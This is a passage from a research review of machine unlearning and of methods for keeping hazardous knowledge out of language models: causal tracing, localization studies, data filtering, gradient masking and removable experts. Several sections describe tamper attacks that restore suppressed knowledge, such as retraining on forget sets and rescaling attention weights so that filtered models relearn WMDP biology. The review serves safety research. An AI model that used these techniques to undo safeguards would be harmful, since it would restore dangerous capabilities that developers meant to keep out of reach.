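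*MemoryLLM* (2026) reports a related result from a different design, a language model whose feed-forward layers work separately from the rest of the network, so that researchers can turn them down gradually. Turning them down hurt performance more on tasks classed as recall than on tasks classed as reasoning. The classification is debatable, since it puts PIQA, which asks how to achieve practical goals, under reasoning and a test of elementary science under recall.

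In the closest follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. That is practical only in small networks, so they used an image classifier trained on photographs in ten classes. To the training data they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 directions with the highest curvature gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the two.

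The result also depended on the images used to estimate the curvature. In another experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues used only correctly labelled photographs for the estimate and edited the whole network, the high-curvature directions favoured the correct labels. When they included the mislabelled photographs, the directions no longer separated correct labels from wrong ones. The ranking of competences in OLMo-2 could therefore change with different layers or a different sample of text. The researchers also warn that their results may not carry over to larger models.

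They also give a mathematical reason why such an edit can delete useful knowledge. In a simplified model, *r* useful features and *d* meaningless ones describe *n* training examples, and the network uses the meaningless ones to memorize wrong labels. Each meaningless feature has a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes indistinguishable from them if its own variance is below

1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*))

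With *n* − *r* = 1,000 and *d* = 250, the threshold is 1.5, so a useful feature with a variance of 1.3 would disappear along with the memorized labels. Knowledge of who runs a particular company could be such a feature. It is correct and occasionally useful, but may be needed too rarely for its variance to reach the threshold.

Deleting these directions sometimes uncovers a competence. Merullo and colleagues trained an image model with random labels on 10% of its images. The deletion reduced the share of those images that the model gave their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. The model had learned enough to classify most of these images correctly, but the memorized labels had overridden that ability, much as memorized wrong sums overrode correct addition in Du and colleagues' experiment. Bernstein and colleagues similarly recovered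 about half of the ability to handle new tasks that a small transformer had lost by memorizing its training tasks.

None of these experiments tests whether curvature predicts which competences resist fine-tuning, but two recent papers connect curvature with training. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tunes a very small language model on narrow data and then trains it on pretraining text again. The more concentrated the fine-tuning data had been, the more curvature contributed to reversing what the model had learned.

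In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same eigenvalue products to protect a model during fine-tuning and unlearning. They let training change only the low-curvature directions, rather than deleting them, so that the model's behaviour on other material stays nearly the same. If *κ* is the largest curvature among the permitted directions in a layer and Δ*W* is the change to its weights, the layer adds at most about ½*κ*‖Δ*W*‖<sup>2</sup> to the disturbance of that behaviour. They report that their method damages general abilities, including closed-book question answering, less than the methods they compared it with.

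That protection covers only what the curvature estimate reflects, and Xiao, Liang and colleagues estimated curvature from 256 web texts. A competence that the model doesn't use for any of those texts has almost no curvature in the estimate, so training can freely change the weights that competence depends on.

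## Does where a competence is stored explain how well it resists?

When Merullo and colleagues deleted the weight directions that few inputs use, the model lost most of its memorized text but could still reason logically. So where a competence is stored matters when someone deletes weights. But fine-tuning adjusts weights until the answers change, and it may do so without altering the weights that hold the competence. Where a competence is stored might therefore explain little about whether it resists fine-tuning.

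### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations or built them into their unlearning methods. Each leads to its own predictions about how easily training suppresses a competence and how easily retraining restores it.

| Explanation | Suppression | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Localized storage: a few weights hold the competence, and little else uses them | Easy, with little damage to other tasks | Slow, if the training changed those weights |
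| Distributed storage: the competence depends on many weights that also serve other tasks | Possible only with damage to those tasks | Fast, because repairing the other tasks also repairs this one |
| Redundant storage: the network holds several copies, or several routes to the answer | Possible only if the training blocks all of them | Fast, if any copy survives |
| Access: fine-tuning changes how the network uses stored information and leaves the information in place | Easy when one change can block many questions at once | Fast in almost every case |

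More than one can be true. For example, a few weights might hold a fact while unlearning only blocks the route to them.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a way to find the activations that carry a fact. The researcher runs the same prompt three times:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and record every activation.
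2. Run it again with random noise added to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one activation with its recorded value from the normal run.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If restoring one activation brings back much of the lost probability, that activation carries information about the fact.

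The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. The feed-forward parts contributed far more at this position than the attention parts, which move information between tokens.

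Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts as a kind of lookup table. An activation pattern that identifies the subject, the key *k*, retrieves a pattern that describes it, the value *v*. They tested this by writing new facts into one layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they chose a *v* that produces "Paris" and changed the layer's weight matrix *W* to

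*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*)

The new matrix maps *k* exactly to *v*. The edit uses *C*, a summary of the keys that occur in ordinary text, to disturb other facts as little as possible. With this method, called ROME, the model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in a standard test.

The success of these edits doesn't show that tracing had found where facts are stored, although it seemed to. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results for 652 facts in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits, but the edits still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only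 to 94.8%.

That result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing explained little more even when scores varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

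Hase and colleagues (2023) suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, repeats the tracing on Google's Gemma 2 2B and edits layers 3 to 10. Tracing is a reasonable way to find a range of layers that works on average, but the 2023 result is evidence against using it to find the best layer for a particular fact.

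### Facts with a known location

Tracing might fail to guide edits because it finds the wrong place, or because the place doesn't matter. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have trained facts into weights they chose in advance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, worked with the feed-forward layers, whose output is

*M* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*

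Each value vector *v<sub>i</sub>* is a row of weights that is the same for every input, while its coefficient *m<sub>i</sub>* depends on the input. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors that it was meant to keep. They then taught it the facts it was meant to lose, changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn those facts in two ways, changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

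Unlearning worked no better in the region that stored the facts than in a different region. With NPO in Llama 3.1 8B, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retention was 0.619 in the storing region and 0.625 in the other. The difference was not significant for any of four unlearning methods in either of two models. The researchers also trained each region to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the two regions did about equally well. In a separate comparison, three existing methods for finding the relevant weights gave a worse trade-off than choosing weights at random.

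This is strong evidence that location matters little for suppression, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues didn't retrain the models afterwards, so the facts might have returned more easily when the unlearning changed the wrong weights.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) included such a test. The researchers continued pretraining two OLMo models on ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then tried to make the models unlearn the details of people from three of the groups.

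Their localization score measures how well a method's weight changes pick out the weights that hold the unwanted details. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, and MemFlex try to find the relevant weights before changing them, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO, does not. OracleGrad is gradient difference restricted to the weights that hold the details. The table shows results for email addresses. The match columns give the share of tokens in the right answer that the model still produced.

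| Method | Localization score, 1B model | Match after unlearning, 1B | Match after unlearning, 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

None of the three practical methods found the right weights, although MemFlex and SimNPO suppressed much of the information. SimNPO also severely damaged general knowledge in the larger model.

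To see whether the details would return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal details of other invented people. They then prompted the models 200 times for each unlearned person's details and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Differences in how well each method had initially suppressed the addresses could partly explain these results in the 1B model, but not the gap between MemFlex and OracleGrad in the 7B model, where both started from a 1.6% match.

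OracleGrad's advantage didn't extend to every kind of detail. SimNPO was just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, although its localization score was still 0.500.

The experiment also lacks the control that Lee, Hwang and colleagues used. OracleGrad targets the right location, but it differs from the other methods in its objective and in how many weights it may change. Running gradient difference on the same number of wrong weights, then repeating the leakage test, would show whether the location itself makes the details harder to restore.

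Boglioni and colleagues also chose artificial places to store the details. Scattered individual weights held the details about as well as whole neurons and attention heads, which fits the idea that a network can store a fact almost anywhere. But the models couldn't memorize the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Ordinary training might spread the details much more widely.

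The best evidence on facts learned in ordinary pretraining comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024). They trained three models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only selected parts of each network. They chose one set of parts by causal tracing. Another set was the layers where linear probes can first identify an athlete's sport, which they call the fact-lookup layers.

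They then retrained the models on the right sport for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. In that case, the model was still giving many of the wrong answers it had learned, so the low score doesn't show that it had lost the right ones.

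Probes give better evidence of a change inside the network. Probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less often after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to select the parts that turn a known sport into an answer, so editing them leaves the knowledge available to other parts. Only the sports task gave a useful relearning test, because in the other tasks the facts returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts the researchers edited.

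### What unlearning changes inside a network

If most unlearning misses the stored information, it must suppress the answers some other way. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by undoing parts of the change. They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn well-known subjects such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They then restored one component at a time, in blocks of five layers, and measured how close the outputs came to those of the original model:

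recovery = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

A value of 1 means the original outputs have fully returned. Restoring the value vectors *v<sub>i</sub>* gave less than 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients *m<sub>i</sub>* in only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs also seemed to help, but mostly by changing later coefficients. When the researchers prevented those changes, restoring the attention outputs gave only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo.

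The value vectors therefore still held what they had held before, but the unlearning had changed how strongly the model used them, which supports the access explanation. The coefficient result is weaker evidence of where the change happened, because the researchers copied the coefficients from a run of the original model, which had already computed its answer by the last layers. Restoring them may have brought in that answer rather than reversed a change made in those layers.

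*TULIP* (2026) addresses a related weakness in patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. If the receiving model has already learned a fact, it may supply the answer itself. *TULIP* therefore uses a receiving model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, this model turns the copied activations into the right answer as well as the model that learned the fact.

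This implies that the network forms the fact in earlier layers and reads it out with general machinery that an oracle model also has. Unlearning should remove the first step and leave the second intact. If it acts on the readout instead, the fact stays in place and other answers can be damaged. Hong and colleagues found that answers to unrelated questions changed as the unwanted answers disappeared. The layer where readout begins varies widely from one input to another, so no single layer is the right target for every fact.

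Patching can also measure how far unlearning reaches. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and record how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. They do this once with activations from an oracle model and once with activations from the unlearned model. If the drops at layer *l* are *a<sub>l</sub>* for the oracle and *b<sub>l</sub>* for the unlearned model, the depth score is

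depth = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *a<sub>l</sub>r<sub>l</sub>* / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *a<sub>l</sub>*, where *r<sub>l</sub>* = *b<sub>l</sub>*/*a<sub>l</sub>*, limited to between 0 and 1

Suppose the oracle's activations cause drops of 2 at one layer and 4 at another, and the unlearned model's cause drops of 1 and 4. The ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the score is (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/6, or 0.83. The unlearning has erased the fact at the second layer but only half erased it at the first. The score excludes layers where even the oracle's activations cause almost no drop, because the original model may be supplying the answer itself.

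The researchers tested the score on 60 small models, half of them trained on the facts in question. It separated the two groups better than any of the 19 other measures tested, including several based only on a model's answers. They also found that one unlearning method can reach different depths for different types of question, so a single forget score can hide facts that the method has barely affected.

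### Hazardous knowledge and toxicity

These studies all concern facts. Atil and colleagues argue that toxicity needs a different objective because models represent it differently. They trained linear probes to recognise toxic text at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the directions the probes learned. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical. A method that pushes activations along one direction in one layer would miss most of the model's representation of toxicity.

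Their objective for toxicity therefore acts on nine layers at once. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the activation at the last token in layer *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the toxicity direction there, the training minimizes

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = E<sub>toxic</sub>[Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*h<sub>i</sub>* · *d<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>]

The loss is zero when the activations for toxic text have no component along any of these directions. In Llama, training only one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while training three or more usually reduced it further. This is some evidence that toxicity is stored across several layers, and it helps explain why the objective designed for hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2–3%.

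The toxicity method had mixed results in other models. The combined score for low toxicity and general knowledge rose from 0.34 to 0.43 in Llama, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 in Mistral 7B and from 0.43 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5 7B. Training was supposed to lower the loss, but it rose above 80 in some of Qwen's late layers and also rose in the late layers of OLMo 3 7B.

Atil and colleagues' method for unlearning hazardous knowledge had a worse failure. It compares the directions of activations rather than their positions, and it adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training. On WMDP, it scored best in three models but scored 0.00 in Llama, where the untreated model scored 0.29. The score multiplies forgetting by general knowledge above guessing level, so a zero probably means the model had lost its general knowledge.

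The comparison doesn't establish that hazardous knowledge is more localized than toxicity. Atil and colleagues didn't measure how the directions for hazardous knowledge change between layers, and those directions might rotate as much as the ones for toxicity. The two tests also differ in kind. An objective that disrupts how a model processes toxic text doesn't necessarily stop it from writing toxic text, wherever the tendency to write it is stored.

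### How the explanations fare

The localized-storage explanation fits isolated facts best. In Deeb and Roger's work, for example, models mostly did not recover invented birthdays after retraining. But although localized storage makes it possible to remove a fact, the experiment with known value vectors shows that unlearning can instead suppress the fact by changing weights elsewhere.

Training on random answers easily suppressed the ability to answer the yes/no questions in BoolQ, even though that ability appears to rely on widely used weights. This contradicts an important prediction of the distributed storage explanation, that such abilities should resist suppression. Distributed storage better explains why unlearning one capital city weakens knowledge of another, and why training on some facts brings back others.

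Redundancy plausibly explains why broad world knowledge resists suppression. A model may have many ways to answer practical questions such as those in PIQA, as it does for the question of whether Ron and Ginny are siblings. Redundancy could also explain why frequent facts are hard to suppress, though frequency and redundancy are hard to separate. However, wording every fact in several ways sometimes made unlearning easier, which is evidence against this explanation. The explanation is also hard to test because nobody has counted how many copies of an ordinary fact a large model holds.

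The access explanation has the widest support. Probes could still find the right answers after models were trained on random ones, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back a suppressed counting skill. But this explanation doesn't by itself account for why some competences are easier to block than others. Zhang and colleagues' finding about variance may partly explain this, since one change can block the answers to many questions that produce similar activations.

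The route that a model takes to an answer also seems to matter. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, mapped the circuit behind each fact in a set about invented authors, meaning the connections that contribute most to the answer. They identified facts that were easy or hard to unlearn, then scored the others by which group's circuits theirs resembled:

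difficulty = (1 − *s*<sub>easy</sub>) / ((1 − *s*<sub>easy</sub>) + (1 − *s*<sub>hard</sub>))

Here *s*<sub>easy</sub> and *s*<sub>hard</sub> are the similarities to the two groups. Averaged over four methods, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on forget sets with high scores than on the standard set, and 3.3 points more effective on sets with low scores. Easy facts tended to have short circuits in the early and middle layers, while hard ones had longer circuits that reached into late layers.

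That pattern doesn't fit easily with the claim that fine-tuning mainly acts on the last layers, since facts that depend on late layers should then be the easiest to suppress. The two findings come from different models and facts, so both could be right. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues also measured only suppression, and an association between circuits and difficulty doesn't show that the circuits cause the difficulty.

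Several results fit none of the explanations. Training on random answers suppressed one entailment task, RTE, but not another, MultiNLI, and it often harmed other tasks more than its target. In LACUNA, each forgotten person's details were stored in a random set of weights of the same size, but the few people whose details leaked after SimNPO were largely the same ones whose details leaked after OracleGrad. Something other than location made those details persist, but too few people's details leaked to identify what it was.

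### Why the easiest competences to suppress may also return fastest

Storage that makes a competence easier to suppress can also make it easier to restore. If a model answers many questions through one shared mechanism, a single change to that mechanism can suppress all the answers, and undoing the change restores them all. Facts that depend on separate weights need separate changes, so they may take longer to suppress, but retraining on one then does little to restore another.

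Palit and colleagues' experiment shows both patterns in one model. The shift common to all the old facts caused a sudden, largely reversible loss, while the changes specific to each fact caused a slow, lasting one. Nobody deliberately suppressed the facts, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often unlearning works this way.

If this is right, a sudden drop in correct answers can indicate a shared block rather than removal. Measurements inside the network are more informative than the answers alone. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 model versions treated with eight unlearning methods and found that many still had internal access to knowledge that no longer appeared in their answers. How much access they had before retraining predicted how much of the knowledge returned.

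## Does removal work better when a network is trained or rebuilt without the competence?

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has the unwanted competence, and often suppresses it without removing it. Developers can instead try to keep the competence out of the network from the start, or rebuild the network without it. Researchers have tested four ways to do this: filtering the pretraining data, steering unwanted knowledge into weights that the developer later deletes, moving it into removable parts of a finished model, and training a new network on the outputs of a suppressed one. Each has withstood retraining better than ordinary unlearning has, but how much better depends heavily on who does the retraining and how.

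### Leaving documents out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they left out text on the biological subjects that WMDP covers. They identified this text by having another language model list the key terms in the 24,453 documents of WMDP's forget set for biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed such documents to a small classifier in the last phase of pretraining and dropped only those the classifier flagged. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as the training. Filtering therefore takes little extra compute, but only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway.

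WMDP questions can be easy to guess, since always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology set. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested the models on 1,076 questions without showing them the options together, and compared the probability the model gave each answer. On this second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not clearly drop.

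The researchers then retrained the models on the forget set itself, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The attack was still small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so anyone with suitable text could easily go further.

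In a second test, the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which teach little or nothing about biological weapons. The retraining quickly restored the scores of unfiltered models that had been fine-tuned to suppress this knowledge, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge.

Adding falsehoods to the filtered data did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with incorrect biology and mixed the result into the last phase of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar with the subject's concepts, which made the answers easier to guess.

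### Answers supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Merullo and colleagues' edited model similarly did better on open-book questions than on closed-book ones.

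To suppress this ability too, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-ons to the weights, in this case at six layers. For harmless text, the training keeps the activations as they were. For harmful text, it makes them perpendicular to the original ones. If *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the original activation at token *t* and *h*(*t*) is the new one, the goal for harmful text is

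*h*(*t*) · *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) = 0

This should scramble whatever the activations encoded about the text, which is also the aim of RMU.

Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. They also resisted two other attacks better than models with filtering alone: prompts containing 16 worked examples, and tampering with the activations. But further fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, as it can other safeguards added by fine-tuning. No model, whatever its defences, withstood an attack that combined retraining with an abstract in the prompt.

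### Filtering single tokens

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few harmful sentences, so a filter that works on whole documents has to keep those sentences or drop the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. A classifier with 224 million weights labelled each token in context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

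Two training methods used the labels. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. To calculate the slowdown, they plotted how the loss on medical text falls as unfiltered models use more training compute. They then found the point where an unfiltered model has the same loss as the filtered one:

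slowdown = *C* / *C*<sub>match</sub>

*C* is the compute used to train the filtered model, and *C*<sub>match</sub> is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The largest model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure the compute an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. A filtered model can probably learn the missing material quickly because its training already covered the language and much of the neighbouring science.

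The filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, with little loss in other subjects. In an open-ended answer, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Linear probes could still separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A successful probe for a subject therefore does not show that a model has knowledge of it.

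That recognition is useful for refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### How much does ignorance slow learning?

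A perfectly filtered model is an oracle model, so by definition it passes the relearning test used to judge unlearning. A developer who plans to publish the weights also needs to know how fast an oracle can learn the missing competence, which depends on more than the model's existing knowledge.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed this with O'Brien and colleagues' published models. The attention parts of a network multiply "query" values by "key" values. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product and the model's outputs the same, but it changes how fine-tuning proceeds. Under plain gradient descent, it has the same effect as training the original key weights at 64 times the learning rate and the original query weights at one sixty-fourth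 of it.

The researchers retrained the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, three times in each condition.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled by 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled by 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model seem resistant. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection once scaling is taken into account.

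Their results support a weaker conclusion. The rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind on held-out questions, which are better evidence of recovered knowledge than questions the model has just been trained on. That gap is uncertain because there were only three runs. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', and the scaling argument holds exactly only for plain gradient descent. But rescaling takes an attacker almost no effort, and it closed more than half of the original 15-point gap. A researcher who compares relearning speeds without trying rescaling could mistake an awkward scaling of the weights for missing knowledge.

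Developers may also be able to make a model learn an excluded subject more slowly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interleaved pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's loss, the resulting model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Some of this resistance may come from how the weights respond to training rather than from the model knowing less medicine. If so, an attacker might find a way around it.

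In protein sequence models, filtering also delays recovery but does not prevent it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, pretrained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the models' performance almost entirely, although larger models needed more compute.

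### Weights reserved for deletion

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering out more text, but that also removes more harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' filter had to flag more harmless than hazardous documents to catch 98% of the hazardous ones.

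Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the text and controls which weights it can change. The developer reserves a small part of each layer, such as one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then follows three rules:

- Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
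- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved weights specialize. Once they have been trained on labelled examples of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights.

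The first test was to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering would have left all the unlabelled Spanish in the final model's training data. When the labels were perfect, gradient masking had no advantage over filtering.

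The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It compared gradient masking with a mild filter, which dropped only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When retrained on biology, the RMU model took 50 steps to match the unfiltered model, the mildly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models each took 350. Gradient masking therefore resisted retraining as well as the strict filter did, while keeping more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

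The model's general performance was slightly weaker, as if it had been trained with about 5–6% less compute. This weakness might itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with filtered models of equal general performance, its recovery eventually followed the same course as that of the mildly filtered model. Much of its advantage over RMU remains, but its small advantage over mild filtering may not be real.

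In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming each their own module, which the developer can switch off or leave on for trusted users. One training run produced five versions of the model and used about a fifth of the compute needed to pretrain five filtered models.

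With labels on only half of the training data, the modular model scored 0.60 on the unwanted subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The modular model therefore had less of the unwanted competence than the filtered models, but still had much of it. On a similar scale, Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown would be about 0.0001, although the subjects and models differ. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. Roland and colleagues add that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap too much.

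### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Gradient masking during pretraining can't help a developer who already has a finished model. For that case, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, developed a method for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The method has four steps:

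1. Find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Copy eight of them in each layer as new experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text can change only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to the remaining weights.

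The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions that contained no life-science material. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
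| Same, after fine-tuning with the new experts temporarily restored | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Same, after fine-tuning without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts left all three models with at least 65% of their original margin over guessing. Much of the knowledge was still in other weights, and RMU produced most of the remaining suppression.

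Jin and colleagues emphasize the fourth row, where scores rose only to between 41% and 55%. They put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model and then deleted the experts again. The experts absorbed much of what would otherwise have restored the hazardous knowledge. A developer can use this method, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the missing experts. The fifth row is closer to that person's situation, and its scores rose to between 56% and 65%. The method still did better than RMU alone, but a large part of the suppressed knowledge came back even in this test, which was easier than retraining on hazardous text because the training text excluded the life sciences.

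Cybersecurity knowledge returned more slowly. The original models scored between 51% and 59% on cybersecurity questions, but after fine-tuning without the new experts, all three scored about 36%.

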